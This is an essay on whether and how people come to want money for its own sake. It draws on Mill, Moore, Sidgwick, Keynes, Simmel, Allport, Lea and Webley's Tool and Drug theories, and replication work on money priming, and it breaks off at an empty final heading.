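# When Acquiring Becomes an End in Itself: The Human Evidence

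## What does it mean for a means to become an end?

A means becomes an end when someone who wanted a thing for what it would bring comes to want it for its own sake. Money is the usual example. Most people want it for what it buys, such as food, housing and safety, but some keep accumulating it long after they have any plan to spend it. Philosophers were arguing about this change by the mid-nineteenth century, and psychologists and economists have since looked for it in laboratories and household accounts. It is hard to detect because a person who loves money and a person who fears running out of it can behave identically for decades.

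### Instrumental and final desire

An *instrumental desire* is a wish for something only because it leads to something else one wants. A *final desire* is a wish for something for its own sake. Philosophers often call final desires "intrinsic".

A person can want the same thing both as an end and as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the case of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly. Similarly, the fact that a saver has a use for her money doesn't rule out that she also wants it for its own sake.

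The same entry describes a less familiar relation. Someone who wants to be civil may hold back from yelling at a drunk in the street. Holding back is part of being civil, rather than a cause of later civility. Thrift can work the same way. A woman who wants to be prudent may leave her savings alone because, to her, that is what being prudent means. She need not love money or be saving for anything in particular.

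How strongly people feel about a thing is a poor guide to whether they value it for itself or for the sake of something else. In *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, the philosopher Levi Tenen (2022) points out that people scowl at a broken-down car and slam its hood even when they value it only for getting about. Whether a substitute would do is also a poor test. Tenen describes a woman who loses a ring that she cares about only because it connects her partner with his or her family's past, and no other ring will serve. He argues that the difference lies in the person's reason for seeking or protecting the thing. When someone values a thing for the sake of something else, the reason is a desire that it contribute to that other thing. He also tentatively allows that such reasons can run in a circle, as when a farmer values himself partly for tending his fields and values tending them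 partly for keeping himself fed. A trader who wants profits to expand the firm, and wants a bigger firm for its profits, would be in a similar circle and could accumulate money without limit while having no final desire for it.

People use "saving for the sake of saving" to describe at least three conditions. Suppose a woman starts saving to buy a house. She may come to enjoy the growing balance for itself and still buy the house. The balance is then an *added end*, a former means that she now wants for itself while still wanting what it was for. Or she may turn down one affordable house after another because she cannot bear to see the balance drop. The house is then a *lost end*, one that no longer guides what she does because the means has taken its place. (If she had just lost interest in owning a house, the end would have lapsed by itself, which is different and more common.) Or she may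 move £200 into savings every payday out of routine, and carry on when the result has stopped mattering to her. This is a *habit*, which involves no love of money and may not involve wanting anything. The situation triggers the behaviour, which does not adjust to the current value of its result.

### Mill on the love of money

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic account in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill held that happiness, meaning pleasure and freedom from pain, is the only thing people desire as an end, but he recognized that they also desire other things, such as virtue, for their own sake. He used the example of money to show how something first desired as a means to happiness can become part of it.

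Mill argued that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and that its whole worth lies in what it buys. But people associate it with satisfying their other desires, and so come to want it for itself. As evidence, he observed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing while the desires that money could serve decline. At that stage, he wrote, people want money "not for the sake of an end, but as part of the end". Merely possessing it makes them happy, and failing to get it makes them unhappy. He thought the same of power and fame, but money is a clearer example because it gives no immediate pleasure of its own, as those two seem to.

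The association account still has defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, in which a small child whose mother regularly appears before the child is fed and changed comes, through reward-based learning, to desire her presence for its own sake. The psychologist Gordon Allport, in his work on functional autonomy, and the sociologist Georg Simmel, in his writing on money, also developed theories of how means become ends.

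Mill did not regard the change as a malfunction, because he thought life would be poor if things we were once indifferent to could not become sources of pleasure in themselves. In his view, utilitarians should tolerate the love of money up to the point where it does the general happiness more harm than good. But his description blurs the difference between an added end and a lost end. The phrase "part of the end" fits an added end. His remark about other desires falling off sounds more like a lost end, but it does not establish one, since a person's desire for travel and good food may fade with age regardless of how he feels about money.

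Later in the chapter Mill gives a separate account of habit. The will begins as the "child of desire" but can pass from the control of desire to that of habit. People may then will a thing they no longer want for itself, or want it only because they will it. Mill distinguishes acts that people perform without noticing, acts that they perform consciously but perhaps against their deliberate preference, such as harmful indulgences, and the steady conduct of someone carrying out a fixed purpose. Only the first two resemble habit as defined above, because a person with a fixed purpose knows what he is pursuing and could explain it. Mill adds that we have no reason to think something good in itself just because it has become habitual.

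He therefore describes two ways a person can keep acquiring money after the original purpose is gone. The person may have come to enjoy owning it, or may carry on without taking any pleasure in it.

### Moore's and Sidgwick's objections

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore criticized Mill's passage on money in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that if happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, coins cannot be part of it, because they are neither in anyone's mind nor a portion of anyone's pleasant feelings. Moore thought Mill had said that money is desirable only as a means, then admitted that people desire it for itself, and then covered the contradiction by treating a means to an end as part of that end. He thought the underlying mistake was to confuse what people desire with what is desirable.

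The jibe about coins is the weaker half of this. In the same passage Mill writes of "sources" of happiness and of the happiness that comes from possession, so a fair reader can take him to mean that the miser enjoys owning money, with no thought of spending it. But if the miser wants money for the pleasure of owning it, money is again a means, only to a nearer end. *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (Skorupski, 2005), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a better reading, on which Mill calls something a "part" of happiness to show that the desire really is for that object. A generous person takes pleasure in the prospect of giving, but does not give in order to obtain the pleasure. Likewise, the miser would want the money itself, and the pleasure would come with it.

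Moore's other charge is correct. The fact that a man wants money for itself does not mean that money is worth wanting for itself.

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), disputed the idea that all human impulses began as desires for pleasure and that other desires grew out of these by association. He could find no evidence for it. As far as anyone can observe, children act on impulses towards outside things at least as much as adults do. Even if every desire had started as a desire for pleasure, that would have little bearing on what adults want now. His point about origins also applies to money. People may now want money for itself even though it began as a means, but a plausible story about association is not enough to show that they do.

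Sidgwick also denied that people always pursue what pleases them. Men have given up every enjoyment, and their lives, for posthumous fame, without expecting to be there to enjoy it. A defender of Mill can answer that the thought of future fame pleased them while they lived. Sidgwick granted that this happens, but insisted that a person may expect a sacrifice to bring him less pleasure than he gives up and still make it.

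Neither critic refutes Mill's observation that people can come to want money for itself. Moore's objection depends on it, since he complains that Mill admits this and then tries to take it back. Their objections do defeat Mill's claim that happiness is the only thing anyone ultimately desires. Sidgwick gives some support to Mill's tolerance of acquired ends. He argued that many pleasures come only to people who want something other than pleasure, and that people are more likely to be happy if they limit how far they consciously aim at happiness. Wanting something for itself can therefore still promote the happiness it was first wanted for.

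### Rival explanations and four tests

An observer has to rule out many mundane explanations before calling someone's pursuit of money a final desire. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes listed eight motives for not spending one's income. Only the last, avarice, looks like treating money as an end, and he defined even that as "insistent inhibitions against acts of expenditure as such", which is closer to a reluctance to spend than to a love of having money.

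Keynes's list includes three of the most important rival explanations. *Precautionary saving* is saving against uncertain future needs, such as illness, job loss or a long life. The *bequest motive* is the wish to leave wealth to heirs or causes. The third is power, in a mild form. Keynes describes people who enjoy independence and the ability to do things, without having anything definite in mind. They still want money for what it makes possible.

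Two more come from Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes wrote that some needs are for superiority over other people, and that these may be insatiable because they rise with the general level of wealth. Someone who wants money for status can therefore pursue it forever while it remains only a means. He also expected that most people would need some work to be contented, even in an age of plenty. For someone who enjoys the work, the money may be little more than a by-product.

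Four tests help to sort these cases.

| Test | Result that points towards money as an end | Rivals that can give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Use: does the pursuit stop when the person can no longer use the thing? | It continues | Heirs, status, enjoyment of the work |
| Enough: does it stop at enough? | It continues | Precaution, heirs, status, power, enjoyment of the work |
| Sacrifice: does the person give up the original end to get more? | Yes, repeatedly | Precaution, heirs, status, power, enjoyment of the work |
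| Reflection: does the person, thinking it over, endorse the pursuit? | Yes, and for no further reason | Any of the five, if the person hides or misjudges the reason |

The use test is the sharpest. In its laboratory form, called outcome devaluation, experimenters make a reward worthless and watch whether the behaviour that earned it stops. Outside the laboratory, money rarely becomes useless, and money left unspent can still be usable. Habit can also look like a final desire in this test, since both keep the behaviour going after the reward loses its value.

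On the enough test, continuing to acquire is weak evidence that acquiring has become an end, because every rival explanation also predicts it. Stopping does not settle the question either, since a person can want a limited amount of something for its own sake, as most music lovers do with concerts.

Only the sacrifice test separates a lost end from an added one, but it requires knowing the original end and observing the person's choices over time. Keynes's essay borrows a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor comes to collect a debt that has been doubling for years. He agrees to wait when offered four thousand pounds next year instead of two thousand now, and he always will. Each delay looks like a sensible investment, and only the whole series shows that he has lost sight of what the money was for.

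The reflection test is modeled on Sidgwick, who borrowed from Bishop Butler the picture of a person sitting down "in a cool hour" to ask what justifies a pursuit. A person can want something without endorsing the want. Tenen's example is a window shopper who would love to use what is on display but does not treat that as a reason to buy it. The test bears mainly on whether the person would count the change as a loss, since a miser may disown the desire for money and still want money for its own sake.

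### A retired shopkeeper

Suppose a man sells his shop at sixty-six. He and his wife have no children, their pensions cover the bills, and he has saved £400,000 so that they can travel. Ten years later he has spent none of it.

So far the use test gives no result, because he may yet need years of nursing care. Economists' data on real retired savers are ambiguous in the same way. The test tells us more if, later in the story, his wife has died, he is dying himself, the state is paying for his care, and he has no will and no cause he wishes to support, yet he still refuses to pay for a taxi and still moves his deposit to whichever account offers the best rate. Precaution and heirs no longer explain this, and neither do status and power if nobody knows what he owns. He may enjoy managing the account, but then a pretend account ought to please him nearly as well. That leaves a final desire or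 a habit, and a neighbour could help to tell them apart by doing his shopping with his bank card. He will mind the balance falling if he wants the money, but he will not much mind what she spends if he only has the habit of keeping his wallet shut.

The enough test uses what he said in the early years about how much money they needed. At sixty-six he told his wife that £400,000 would last them the rest of their lives. When interest had raised their savings to £450,000, he said they needed £500,000. The increase is a precaution if he had been reading about nursing-home fees, but looks more like status if his brother-in-law had just sold a bigger shop. A target that rises whenever the balance does, without any such news, is harder to explain by either motive.

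Then his wife asks to see Lisbon. The trip would cost £3,000, less than one per cent of the savings, and travel is what the savings were for. One refusal would prove little, but if he says "next year" every year until she can no longer manage the journey, he has become Carroll's tailor, and travel is a lost end, unless he had just lost interest in going abroad. If they go, and he visibly enjoys checking the balance each evening at the hotel, the money is an added end and they have given up nothing for it.

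If asked about it, he might say that he likes knowing the money is there, which could mean that he values the security or the sum itself. One test is whether he would give all of it to an insurer who guaranteed to pay for anything the two of them ever wanted to buy. He would accept if he wanted security and refuse if he wanted the money itself, as a collector might refuse to part with his stamps. Or he might say that he wishes they had gone to Lisbon, and that he knew they could afford it but could never make himself book the tickets. He would then be less like Mill's lover of money than like the people in Mill's account of habit, who go on willing what they would not choose on reflection.

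## Is money wanted only for what it buys?

The shopkeeper is unusual, since most people spend what they earn. But in *Money as tool, money as drug*, the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley (2006) argued that what people can get with money is at best part of why they want it. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed their article with 23 commentaries, many of them critical, and a reply. Lea and Webley show convincingly that people behave oddly around money, but their case that people want it for more than it brings them is much less convincing.

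### A strong motive with no history

Most strong human motives, such as hunger and sexual desire, help people survive or reproduce, and other animals have similar ones. The desire for money is an exception. Money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced a desire for it, and people from societies without money take to it quickly when they encounter it.

Money is still a strong motive. When the psychologist Adrian Furnham doubted this in a commentary, Lea and Webley cited a 1953 experiment in which Schwab asked patients to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They lasted about 45 seconds at first, 75 with strong urging and in some cases hypnosis, and 110 when he held out a five-dollar bill, worth about $30 in 2006. The experiment shows that money motivates people, but not why, since the patients may have been thinking about what five dollars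 would buy.

Lea and Webley set out two explanations of why people want money. According to *Tool Theory*, people want money only because, and only as far as, they can exchange it for other things. The theory explains the desire for money in the same way as the desire for bricks, which no other animal wants but which provide shelter, which many animals want. According to *Drug Theory*, money also triggers motives that evolved to secure other things, without supplying those things. Saccharin does this to the taste for sugar, because it is sweet but does not nourish. Similarly, a male grayling butterfly will pursue a cardboard disc as if it were a female, and people weep over characters in novels.

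The word "drug" is misleading here because it means an incentive that lacks its natural function, and implies neither addiction nor a final desire. Lea and Webley say that their theory would be less attractive, but not useless, if money were not addictive. A drug also need not be wanted as an end. A dieter may want saccharin only as a means of losing weight, though her tongue responds to it as it would to sugar. Final desires, for their part, can serve the function they evolved for, as when parents want their children to thrive for the children's own sake. So Drug Theory could be true even if nobody wanted money as an end. It would show only that the pull of money is stronger than its usefulness explains.

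### Can Tool Theory explain the oddities?

Lea and Webley base their case on a collection of findings that they think a simple Tool Theory cannot explain. They admit that a sufficiently sophisticated version of either Tool Theory or Drug Theory could almost certainly explain them all, so the important question is how far Tool Theory has to be stretched to do so.

In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. Lea later found that people remembered old British coins as larger than the identical coins under their new decimal names, which were worth less after a decade of inflation. He and Webley see no obvious way for Tool Theory to explain this. But people remembered the coins that had bought more as larger, so the distortion seems to follow purchasing power. The studies also measured how big people thought coins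 were, which is different from how much they wanted them.

A second oddity is *money illusion*, the tendency to respond to the face amount of money instead of what it will buy. Suppose a nurse gets a 3 per cent rise in a year when prices go up by 5 per cent. She can buy about 2 per cent less, yet she may feel better off than if her pay had fallen by 2 per cent while prices stood still. Experimenters have produced the illusion in the laboratory, but it also matters outside the laboratory. Child-support payments in the United States have lost value partly because judges, lawyers and parents thought in face amounts.

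Lea and Webley argue that if money's appeal does not fully match its buying power, a pure Tool Theory is inadequate. This seems too quick, because people can misjudge what money will buy without wanting it for its own sake. The psychologist Eldar Shafir and his colleagues, whom Lea and Webley cite, attribute the illusion to the difficulty of thinking about money's face value and its buying power at the same time. The nurse would be a problem for Tool Theory if she did the arithmetic correctly and still preferred the bigger number.

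People also resist new forms of money. The British press was furious when a coin replaced the pound note in 1983, and Americans would not use the Susan B. Anthony dollar coin of 1979. Lea and Webley take such reactions as a sign that people become attached to particular notes and coins. But they also note that two economists explained the dollar coin's failure on purely practical grounds, and that people in many countries adopted credit and debit cards quickly.

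The collapse of a currency is more informative because it is about as close as ordinary life comes to the use test. People quickly abandon a currency once it is worthless. A commentary by Paul Romanowich and colleagues includes a photograph of a German woman using devalued marks as kindling after the First World War. Lea and Webley answer that some people keep old notes, and that Latin Americans who gave up on their own currencies still wanted dollars. But dollars could still buy things, and the old notes may just be souvenirs.

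The attitude scales are the weakest evidence that people want money for its own sake. Thomas Tang and his colleagues found that people's feelings about money, such as whether they think it good or evil, are almost unrelated to how carefully they budget. Lea and Webley conclude that money has a tool-like side and a drug-like side. But many people love their cars and neglect to maintain them, so a gap between feelings and careful management is weak evidence of a drug-like side. Tang's scale also measures whether people see money as a sign of achievement or a source of respect, freedom or power, and most of these are things that money brings.

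The best evidence comes from situations where people refuse to use money. Young adults in Britain think it inappropriate to give their mothers money as a present, though a book token with a stated value is often much more acceptable. Lea and Webley argue that if money were only a tool, it would be the best gift, because the recipient could buy exactly what she wanted. There is also a partial taboo on paying a neighbour for help, and many societies accept transfers of wealth in marriage but stigmatise open payment for sex.

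A present does more than supply goods. It also shows that the giver has thought about this particular person, and as the psychologist David Booth pointed out in his commentary, cash does not show that. Customs also vary, and in Ghana a gift of money is a sign of respect. A son's reluctance to give his mother £20 as a present is not evidence that either of them wants money for more than what it buys.

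A result reported in a commentary by Arthur Markman and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Tool Theory. They approached German students who smoked at the end of a long lecture. They kept half of them in the classroom with a cup of coffee, which made them want a cigarette, and took the other half outside to smoke. Then they sold raffle tickets at 25 pfennigs each for a draw a week later. Some students could win three cartons of cigarettes, and others could win about the same value in cash. Students who had just smoked bought tickets for the cash fairly often, but those craving a cigarette rarely did, although the cash would have paid for the cigarettes.

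People evidently do not always think of money as a means to what they want at the time. But the students who stopped thinking of its usefulness wanted it less, whereas evidence for Drug Theory would have to show people wanting it more.

Misers would be such a case, but Lea and Webley mention them only briefly. The philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett objected that real miserliness, meaning hoarding money just to have it and not for status or security, is extremely rare, and noted that Lea and Webley had cited no figures on how common it is. In their reply, Lea and Webley agreed that misers are unusual.

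### Trading and play

Lea and Webley call Drug Theory "feeble" unless it specifies which natural incentives money imitates. They propose two.

One is trade. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers showed how evolution could favour helping unrelated individuals who are likely to return the help, if the animals are intelligent, live long and stay in permanent groups. Humans meet these conditions. Lea and Webley infer that we evolved to enjoy exchange itself, and that money can give us the feeling of a good exchange even when there is no real trade, or no advantage in it. This fits the gift taboos well. Close relatives do not keep exact accounts with each other, so a son who gives his mother cash seems to be treating her as a trading partner.

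The other is play with objects. Children like to carry small things about and swap them, and coins suit this well. Lea and Webley predicted that money might work less well as a tool if it became more abstract, and they pointed to stories of people who cannot control their spending when they pay by card. Many people now go weeks without touching a coin and show no obvious loss of interest in money, although that does not settle whether they manage it as well as they did with cash.

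Lea and Webley expected this proposal to be their most controversial, and it was. The psychiatrist George Ainslie agreed that money has an emotional value beyond its use, but asked why an instinct for reciprocity or play should make coins look larger or leave people insensitive to inflation. He thought it was enough to say that money makes a good prize because it is hard to get and everyone competes for it. Several of his acquaintances admitted that they were tempted to drive farther for cheaper petrol than the saving justified, just for the sensation of winning. Lea and Webley replied that Drug Theory becomes dangerously vague without specific instincts. Both objections seem to have merit, since the two instincts do not explain most of the list and a general love of prizes would explain almost anything.

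### Fear, air miles and food

The psychologists Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace complained that Lea and Webley had overlooked what people learn within their own lifetimes. In a 1953 experiment, dogs that had learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock went on jumping long after the shocks stopped. Kemp and Grace suggested that some workaholics similarly keep working because they fear poverty, even though they may never experience it.

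Lea and Webley accepted that fear learned in this way could be very persistent. They were more sceptical of the wider claim that money is a conditioned reinforcer, a token that became rewarding through its links with many other rewards. They said that almost all the animal experiments had paired a token with a single reward, and that people in token experiments already understand money.

Kemp and Grace also found a way to test Drug Theory using frequent-flyer miles, a "near-money" that people collect in accounts but that buys very little. If part of money's appeal has nothing to do with its usefulness, people should overvalue miles even more than they overvalue money. In a British study, people would pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth between £7 and £12. In New Zealand, the median offer for 1,000 points was NZ$50, although the points were worth NZ$12.50 based on the price of a cheap ticket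 and cost the airline about NZ$3.61.

The results are in the direction Drug Theory predicts, and Lea and Webley welcomed them. But Kemp and Grace acknowledged that nobody had researched the question rigorously. Few people know what an air mile is worth, and a traveller who is 100 miles short of a free flight has a good reason to pay more than the miles are usually worth. A better experiment would first tell people the exact value of a mile.

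Giorgio Ascoli, a neuroscientist, and Kevin McCabe, an economist, disputed the contrast between drugs and natural incentives. They pointed out that food, the standard example of a natural incentive, has much in common with a drug. When people have skipped a meal or two and crave food, scans show activity in the brain's dopamine system resembling that of addicts waiting for a dose. The hypothalamus, which monitors the body's energy, does become more active in people who have fasted for 36 hours. Laboratory rats live about 30 per cent longer on roughly 60 per cent of what they would choose to eat. Ascoli and McCabe suggested that people with unlimited food eat largely because they are addicted to it.

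Their explanation is scarcity. For most of human history, food and opportunities for barter were valuable and hard to come by, so it made sense for people to evolve an appetite for them that doesn't stop when they have enough. Lea and Webley called this a valuable extension of their argument. It also adds a rival explanation for people who never seem to have enough. Their appetite may never have had a limit, so a means need not have become an end.

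### Is it irrational to value money for itself?

The philosopher Adrian Walsh objected to an assumption that he found in the article, namely that any attitude to money that is not instrumental must be irrational. He traced it to Aristotle, who held that money is an instrument and cannot be a proper goal. A boatbuilder reaches his goal when the boat is ready to sail, but there is no point at which someone has finished making money. (This proves less than it seems to, since nobody finishes being a friend either.)

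Walsh gives the example of a person who refuses to sell something at any price because of what selling it would express, which need not be irrational. Lea and Webley replied that they did not mean to equate using money as a tool with being rational, or its drug effects with being irrational, since someone can use money purely as a tool without reasoning about it, and the drug effects need not come from an irrational process.

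Walsh does not give an example of a final desire for money, because refusing money on principle is different from wanting it for itself. But his objection does refute a bad argument that no such desire exists. Mill thought the love of money could be a harmless part of someone's happiness, and Lea and Webley's biological account does not rule that out.

### What happened to money priming

Later in 2006 the psychologist Kathleen Vohs and two colleagues published experiments that seemed to support the idea that money affects people in ways unrelated to spending. They reported that subtle reminders of money, such as pictures of banknotes, made people less willing to help others and keener to work alone. Psychologists call this *money priming*. Dozens of similar findings followed, including one that reminders of money make people more supportive of free markets.

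Other researchers then tried to repeat them. Discover's *social priming money for nothing* reports that Doug Rohrer, Hal Pashler and Christine Harris found no effect in four large experiments. Eugene Caruso, who had led the original research on free markets, worked with two new colleagues to test five ways of reminding people of money, and none had a consistent effect. Another pair of researchers had suggested that the effect depends on how people rate their own social status. FORRT's *A Fresh Look on Money Priming*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a later team tested for this in four ways and found nothing statistically significant.

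Vohs defended the effect in *Money Priming Can Change People’s Thoughts, Feelings, Motivations, and Behaviors* (2015). She listed 63 supporting experiments, counted 102 more, and suggested that differences between the participants might explain the failures. Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks replied in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* (2016) that counting successes is a poor method when researchers are less likely to publish failures. In one of Vohs’s tables, 85 per cent of the results were statistically significant, although experiments of that size should have detected the effect only about 70 per cent of the time.

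The most complete meta-analysis, *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019), combined 246 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had been reminded of money would score higher than a randomly chosen person who had not about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The estimate is probably too high, because Lodder and colleagues found several signs of publication bias, and where a study had predicted an effect only in some participants, their main analysis left the others out. The largest effects came from laboratory experiments in which people handled real money and researchers measured their behaviour, so there may be a real effect under those conditions.

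The failures do not discredit all priming. *Priming Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis covering many sorts of reminder, reported a moderate effect overall. The failures also do not bear directly on Lea and Webley's article, which came out before the money-priming experiments. But anyone relying on a striking laboratory result about money, including the one about children and coins, should want to know how many similar experiments found no effect and went unpublished.

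## Can a motive outlive the need that formed it?

Lea and Webley explained money's appeal by older instincts that it happens to trigger. Two earlier writers thought no special instinct was necessary, because almost anything people do for a purpose can become an end in itself. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), attributed this change to the limits of human attention. The American psychologist Gordon Allport, in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), thought adult motives normally form this way.

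### Simmel on losing sight of the end

Simmel started from the fact that people have limited mental energy. A man building a house to keep his family dry has to get the foundations right first, and thinking about his family takes attention away from that work. He will serve them best by treating the foundations, for the time being, as his only goal. Simmel thought people would never have got beyond the most primitive tasks if they had had to keep their final purposes constantly in mind.

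Simmel also noticed that value spreads between connected things. People admire a great poet's weak poems because his other poems are good, and a whole family shares in one member's disgrace. In the same way, some of the value of an end passes to the means. This is close to Mill's association account, but Simmel added a historical claim. As work becomes more specialized and competition gets harder, more steps separate people from what they ultimately want, and so more of them spend their lives absorbed in the steps.

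So far this explains only why people stop thinking about their ends. Simmel himself held that an end can still guide people's actions after they stop thinking about it. If the builder's family emigrated, he would presumably stop building, even if he had not thought about them all morning. The foundations would have become an end in themselves only if he carried on. Simmel's explanation of this further step is thin. He said that people set their ends by will, not reasoning, so logic does not stop them from adopting a former means as an end. This allows for the change but does not show how often it happens or to whom.

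Simmel considered money the extreme case because it is purely a means. A hammer is useful for a few jobs, but money can buy anything on sale, so it becomes more attractive as more things come onto the market. He suggested that people value a thing only as a means if they drop it as soon as they find a better one. This test can rarely be applied to money unless a currency collapses, because hardly anything is better for buying things in general.

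Simmel's miser enjoys the power stored up in unspent money without daydreaming about what he could buy. Spending the money would destroy that power. Money cannot disappoint him, because it has no hidden qualities for him to discover once he owns it, but it can disappoint someone who expected it to make him happy. Simmel used this to explain avarice in old age, when physical pleasures and ideals lose their appeal and power is the one thing left to want. He also claimed that greed was strongest in periods when religion and other final purposes had lost their hold on society, such as the decline of Greece and Rome.

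In these last two cases, the earlier ends fade first and money then takes their place. If that is right, money did not cause the old man to lose his love of food or travel, and taking his money away would not bring it back. Simmel gave no evidence about how common either sequence is.

### Are all ends really means?

Simmel also claimed that turning a means into an end is less irrational than it looks, because ends are ultimately means too. Nothing people attain satisfies them for good, he argued. Each success turns out to be a stage on the way to something else, so people almost arbitrarily call one point the end. Whether something is a means or an end would then depend only on one's standpoint.

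This doesn't follow, because one desire can come after another without the first having been for the sake of the second. A woman who enjoys a concert and afterwards wants supper did not go to the concert in order to have supper. Simmel also needs the distinction between means and ends, since he describes greed and avarice as pathological. If everyone's ends were just means at which they happened to stop, it is hard to see what would be wrong with the miser. His argument does support a weaker claim, that people are often wrong about what will finally content them.

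### Allport's thesis and his examples

Allport opposed psychologists who traced every adult interest to a few inborn drives. Freud's followers emphasised the sex drive. William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, treated inborn instincts as the source of all human striving. On this view, a collector of bric-a-brac, a philanthropist and a mother might all be acting on the parental instinct.

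Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and could in principle be traced back to infancy. But he thought the earlier motive stops supplying the energy, just as a seed stops feeding the tree that grew from it. "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional," he wrote. He called this independence *functional autonomy*. The psychologist Robert Woodworth had already proposed in 1918 that activities which begin as steps towards satisfying hunger or another drive can become drives themselves.

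Allport begins with examples from everyday life. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. A miser learns thrift when he is desperately poor and grows more miserly even after he has escaped poverty. A businessman who has long been secure "works himself into ill-health, and sometimes even back into poverty" to carry on his plans.

In each case Allport assumes that he knows the original motive and that it has gone. The sailor may have enjoyed the adventure and company of the sea from his first voyage, and so may miss something he always wanted. The miser may still be afraid of poverty. The businessman is more informative because he appears to fail the sacrifice test. If he went into business for security, he has given up that security for the business. But he may have misjudged a risk, and if he would rather be poor than stop, he has come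 to want the business for its own sake, not the money.

Allport's best example is about a mother rather than wealth. A young woman has a child she does not want, and looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law and hopes for support in old age. She comes to love the child. Years later her son is a criminal who drains her savings, the neighbours criticize her for indulging him, and the law no longer holds her responsible for him, yet she stands by him. Allport removes the original motives one at a time, as the tests for money require. McDougall could still answer that she had the parental instinct all along and that caring for the child awakened it.

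### How good is the evidence?

Allport thought experiments and clinical cases showed the point more clearly, and he listed nine kinds of evidence, which vary greatly in quality.

Some of the evidence concerns animals. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often went on performing it when they were full. Rats trained to take a long, difficult path kept to it for a time after they had learned an easier one. A researcher named Olson twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears to make them scratch and clean themselves. A month later the ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them a great deal. Molluscs that burrow in time with the tide kept up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory that had no tide.

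In all of these cases behaviour outlasted its original cause. But most of the effects were brief or of unknown length, and Allport acknowledged that Olson's experiment did not settle whether the scratching was permanent. More importantly, none of the cases shows an animal coming to want something new. A rat that is no longer hungry but still runs its old route may only have a habit, and the mollusc may only have an internal clock. Allport's example of a baby who repeatedly throws down a spoon doesn't show a new want either, because the baby seems to have enjoyed the throwing from the beginning, rather than first using it as a means to something else.

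In the 1920s, Bluma Zeigarnik reported experiments in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones, and Maria Ovsiankina reported that people tended to return to interrupted tasks unprompted. Allport took this to mean that finishing even a trivial task becomes a need in its own right. Ghibellini and Meier's *Interruption, recall and resumption* combined the published studies and found no memory advantage across 38 publications, in which people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one. The tendency to return did hold up, with people resuming interrupted tasks about 67 per cent of the time across 21 publications.

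Ghibellini and Meier compare this rate with a chance rate of 50 per cent, which seems arbitrary, since nobody knows how often a bored student would resume a half-finished puzzle anyway. But in one study, people returned to the interrupted task even when they had interesting alternatives, so the wish to finish is probably real. However, it ends when the task does, usually within minutes, so it is a poor model for forty years of accumulating money.

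Allport's clinical evidence was that a single accident or bereavement can leave a lifelong phobia, and that patients often keep their symptoms after psychoanalysis has uncovered the cause. He cited a man who knew that a locomotive had terrified him as a child but was still terrified as an adult. Such fears outlast the danger, but the failure of psychoanalysis doesn't show that the original fear has gone, because a patient can learn where a fear came from and still have it.

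The remaining evidence is about people's interests, and most of it is compatible with other explanations:

- People tend to like what they are good at. Allport thought that skills turn into interests, as when a student takes a course because the hour is convenient and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. People may also become good at things because they already like them.
- Workers who had speeded up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. They may have formed a habit, or feared that slowing down would look like slacking.
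- People with strong artistic interests notice more of the art news in a paper. This shows that an interest directs attention, wherever the interest came from.
- If craftsmanship and maternal care are not instincts, Allport argued, they must be autonomous. But a motive can be acquired and still depend on something else, as a taste for overtime depends on overtime pay.

### Why don't people become obsessed with walking?

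McDougall had objected to Woodworth's idea in 1920. If practising an activity turns it into a drive, the activities people have practised most should be their strongest drives. Adults have perfected walking, talking and getting dressed, yet they mostly do these things for some other reason.

Allport conceded that Woodworth had put the point badly. He replied that a skill drives people only while they are still acquiring it. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a new driver wants to drive, but once the skill is automatic, it becomes a mere tool. Some interests last because nobody completes them. A scholar always has another problem, and a craftsman can always do better work. Allport called such interests "recurrent sources of discontent".

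Allport's reply undermines much of his own evidence. A rat on a familiar route and a worker who has settled into a faster pace have finished learning, so under the amended rule nothing should drive their behaviour. Allport also admitted in a footnote that some people seem to like walking or talking for its own sake. And in an experiment that Ghibellini and Meier describe, people still showed an interest in puzzles after completing them. So incompleteness may strengthen a motive without being what sustains it.

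McDougall was not persuaded that any acquired ability has a driving force of its own. He said he could find no clear instances, though he granted that he could not prove there were none, and he put the burden of proof on his opponents. His discussion of phobias suggests how he would have explained most of Allport's cases. For a person with a phobia of running water, the sight of water has become a new trigger for the fear everyone has, and no separate capacity for fear has been acquired. A miser's bank balance could similarly be a new trigger for an old fear of want. If so, the miser should welcome an insurer's guarantee like the one imagined for the retired shopkeeper.

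In 1940 Allport told a critic that it is more reasonable to take a motive at face value unless someone can show that an instinct lies behind it. Neither man had an experiment that would settle the question.

### Wealth has no finishing line

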